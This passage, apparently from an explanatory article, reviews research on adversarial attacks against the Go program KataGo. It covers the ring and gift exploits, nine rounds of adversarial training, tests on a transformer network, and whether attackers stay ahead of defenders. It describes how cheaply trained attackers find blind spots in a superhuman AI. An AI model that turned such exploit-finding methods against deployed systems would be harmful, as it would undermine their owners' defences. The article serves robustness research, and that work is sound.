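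Tseng and colleagues attacked a December 2023 version of KataGo, which had trained on these positions for a year. One attacker used a new kind of ring. Another, with 6% of the victim's training compute, won 91% of games at 512 visits without rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones as though it could take one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer called this a simple blind spot of two or three moves. Similar shapes often occur in normal games, where they are harmless, and the network's predictions didn't change when the developer changed the repetition rule.

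In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older ring attacker against the May version for 293 GPU-days. It learned to build a larger ring and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits.

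### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence started with the undefended KataGo as the victim and the original ring attacker, and trained them in turn. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved victim.

After nine rounds, the victim lost a small percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against, as long as it had enough search. It was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original KataGo at 4,096 visits but still clearly superhuman. The ninth attacker, which the victim had not trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. That attacker's total compute was 26% of the victim's.

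Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had no access to the intermediate victims. Both found new versions of the ring attack and won most games at 512 visits but very few at 4,096.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs known to have this weakness used, or probably used, *convolutional* networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. To test whether the convolutional design caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professionals.

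Without further training, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer-based program at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness therefore does not require convolution. A much deeper transformer might still avoid it, but Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only opponents of equal strength rarely reaches these positions.

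The table gives the attackers' win rates against victims using different amounts of search. Compute is the attacker's total as a share of the victim's. Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than Wang and colleagues did, so the original attacker's share is 10%.

| Victim | Attack | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original ring | 10% | – | 97% | – |
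| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine-round victim | Ninth attacker | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine-round victim | Separate attacker A | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Nine-round victim | Separate attacker B | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
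| Vision transformer | Ring | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The last compute figure is so high because the transformer trained for only 563 GPU-days, while the attacker's total includes the 2,223 GPU-days spent training the original attacker. The additional training against the transformer took 409 GPU-days.

### Every attacker against every victim

Tseng and colleagues played every attacker from the nine rounds against every victim, as in the master tournaments used to detect cycling. They arranged the win rates in a grid, with victims in rows and attackers in columns, both in order of training. The diagonal pairs each victim with the attacker trained to beat it. Cells below the diagonal show later victims against earlier attackers, and cells above it show the reverse.

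With at least 16 visits, the attackers won much more often against victims from earlier rounds than against those from later rounds, where their win rates were low. Each side could generally beat the other's earlier versions, which is called historical progress in work on evolved creatures, so neither was cycling or forgetting. One reason for the victims' progress is that their training data still included games from every earlier round. The separate attackers were used to test for global progress, and the victim did well against them only when it searched a lot.

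A low win rate in this grid may reflect a weak attacker rather than a strong defence. On the diagonal, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did badly against their own victims, which makes those victims look unusually robust, but the ninth attacker beat all three victims, even at high search. The three earlier attackers had probably settled on poor strategies, and the sixth and eighth had also trained only briefly.

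### Three definitions of robustness

A program doesn't have to play perfectly to be useful, so Tseng and colleagues propose three less demanding standards.

*Human robustness* means that the program doesn't make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. The program fails if an all-knowing observer could pick moments at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better. All the defended programs fail, because an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring or decline to give away two stones.

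*Training-compute robustness* is the least compute needed to train an opponent that beats the program at a chosen rate while using no more compute per move than the program does. It is the budget at which the curve s(c) from the previous section reaches that rate, so known attacks give only an upper limit. For a 50% win rate, the program's own training compute is also an upper limit, because a copy of the program would win half its games against it. The successful attacks on the defended KataGo networks needed far less compute than was used to train those networks.

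*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly a program's win rate against an attacker rises as the program searches more. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues had each victim play a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. The victims did poorly against the strongest attackers, which took more search to beat than the copy did. They did fairly well against the gift attacker and separate attacker A, whose win rates fell quickly as the victims searched more. A program can therefore be robust to an attack in this sense and yet make a blunder that no amateur would.

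### Later networks

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the estimated probability of a successful ring attack was 23.9% against this network, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional one. The mixed network also played better in general. But these were recorded games from an existing attacker, and earlier defences also handled fixed attacks well. Both networks had also learned from human games instead of self-play.

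The KataGo project released transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. This is encouraging, but nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against an opponent trained to find mistakes.

### The argument for an endless race

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance between attack and defence seems to favour attackers. One could go further and argue that the contest will never end, on three premises:

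1. Every defended program still has an exploitable flaw.
2. An attacker can find that flaw for less than the defence cost.
3. Each repair removes only the flaw that the last attack revealed.

If all three remain true after every repair, an attacker can always find another successful attack with the resources it has. The race could still end in principle, since double oracle would eventually finish even in Go. The practical question is whether flaws run out, or become too hard to find, within a realistic number of repairs.

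Every Go program almost certainly still has a flaw in the weak sense that it falls short of perfect play, since nobody can compute perfect play on a full-size board. Neither the ring attacks nor the gift attack worked on boards smaller than 11 by 11, where a program can come much closer to perfect play.

The defence did make the remaining flaws harder to exploit. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker won 97% of games against the undefended KataGo, while the separate attackers won only 4% and 5% against the nine-round victim. But the ninth attacker won 59% at the same setting, so at least one serious flaw remained. A stalled attacker is also weak evidence of safety, because the original one made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts.

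Whether attack takes less compute than defence depends on what counts as defence. The nine-round victim's total of about 28,300 GPU-days includes 21,681 for KataGo's original training, which it needed to play well. The nine repairs took 282. The other 6,330 or so went into training the original attacker and its first eight successors, which supplied the examples for those repairs.

The ninth attacker built on the same 6,330 GPU-days and used 1,005 more. Its total compute was 26% of the victim's, but about 11% more than hardening KataGo took. A separate attacker, A, is better evidence for the premise. It used 1,401 GPU-days, about a fifth of the compute used for hardening, and won 81% of games at 512 visits. So attack clearly took less compute than hardening at moderate search, but these experiments don't establish the same at high search.

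It is also unclear whether attacks are starting to need more compute. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more compute against a defended network than against an undefended one, and thought that much more adversarial training might make the compute needed to exploit KataGo impractical. Yet the successful ring attacks on KataGo's main networks took a further 1,155, 1,098 and 293 GPU-days of training, and the last had the highest win rate. The networks and training schedules differed, so these figures don't settle the question.

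The rings suggest that repairs generalise poorly. The nine-round victim had trained against many variants that look nearly the same to a person, and it still lost to another. An attacker needs to find only one variant that works, and KataGo's developer points out that rings can differ in size, the groups inside them, the number of liberties and many other ways, which combine into an enormous number of situations.

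But repairs sometimes helped against attacks that the victim had never seen. The ring attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 5% against the nine-round victim, which had not trained against it. The victims' resistance to this attacker improved over the first four rounds and then levelled off. Apart from the gift attack, almost all the successful attacks on KataGo with search exploited the same misunderstanding of rings. A network that learned the general rule might resist most of them at once, in which case the attacks would reflect one unsolved problem instead of an endless supply of new ones.

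Nine rounds are probably too few to judge this defence. Double oracle often needs many more, and the weak attackers in some of these rounds may have taught the victim little. Each attacker also started from the previous one, so its training did little to push it towards attacks other than a ring. Tseng and colleagues stopped when they did because training attackers took 18 times as much compute as repairing the victim. They suggest finding attacks with less compute, so that a victim can train against many more of them, or helping the victim learn more from each one.

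They also suggest PSRO, DeepNash's method and defences that keep updating while an attacker trains, but they tested none of these. More varied training might expose rings without anyone pointing them out. Population training did not stop Ding's attackers in Street Fighter II, but those agents were not superhuman, so that result is weak evidence about KataGo.
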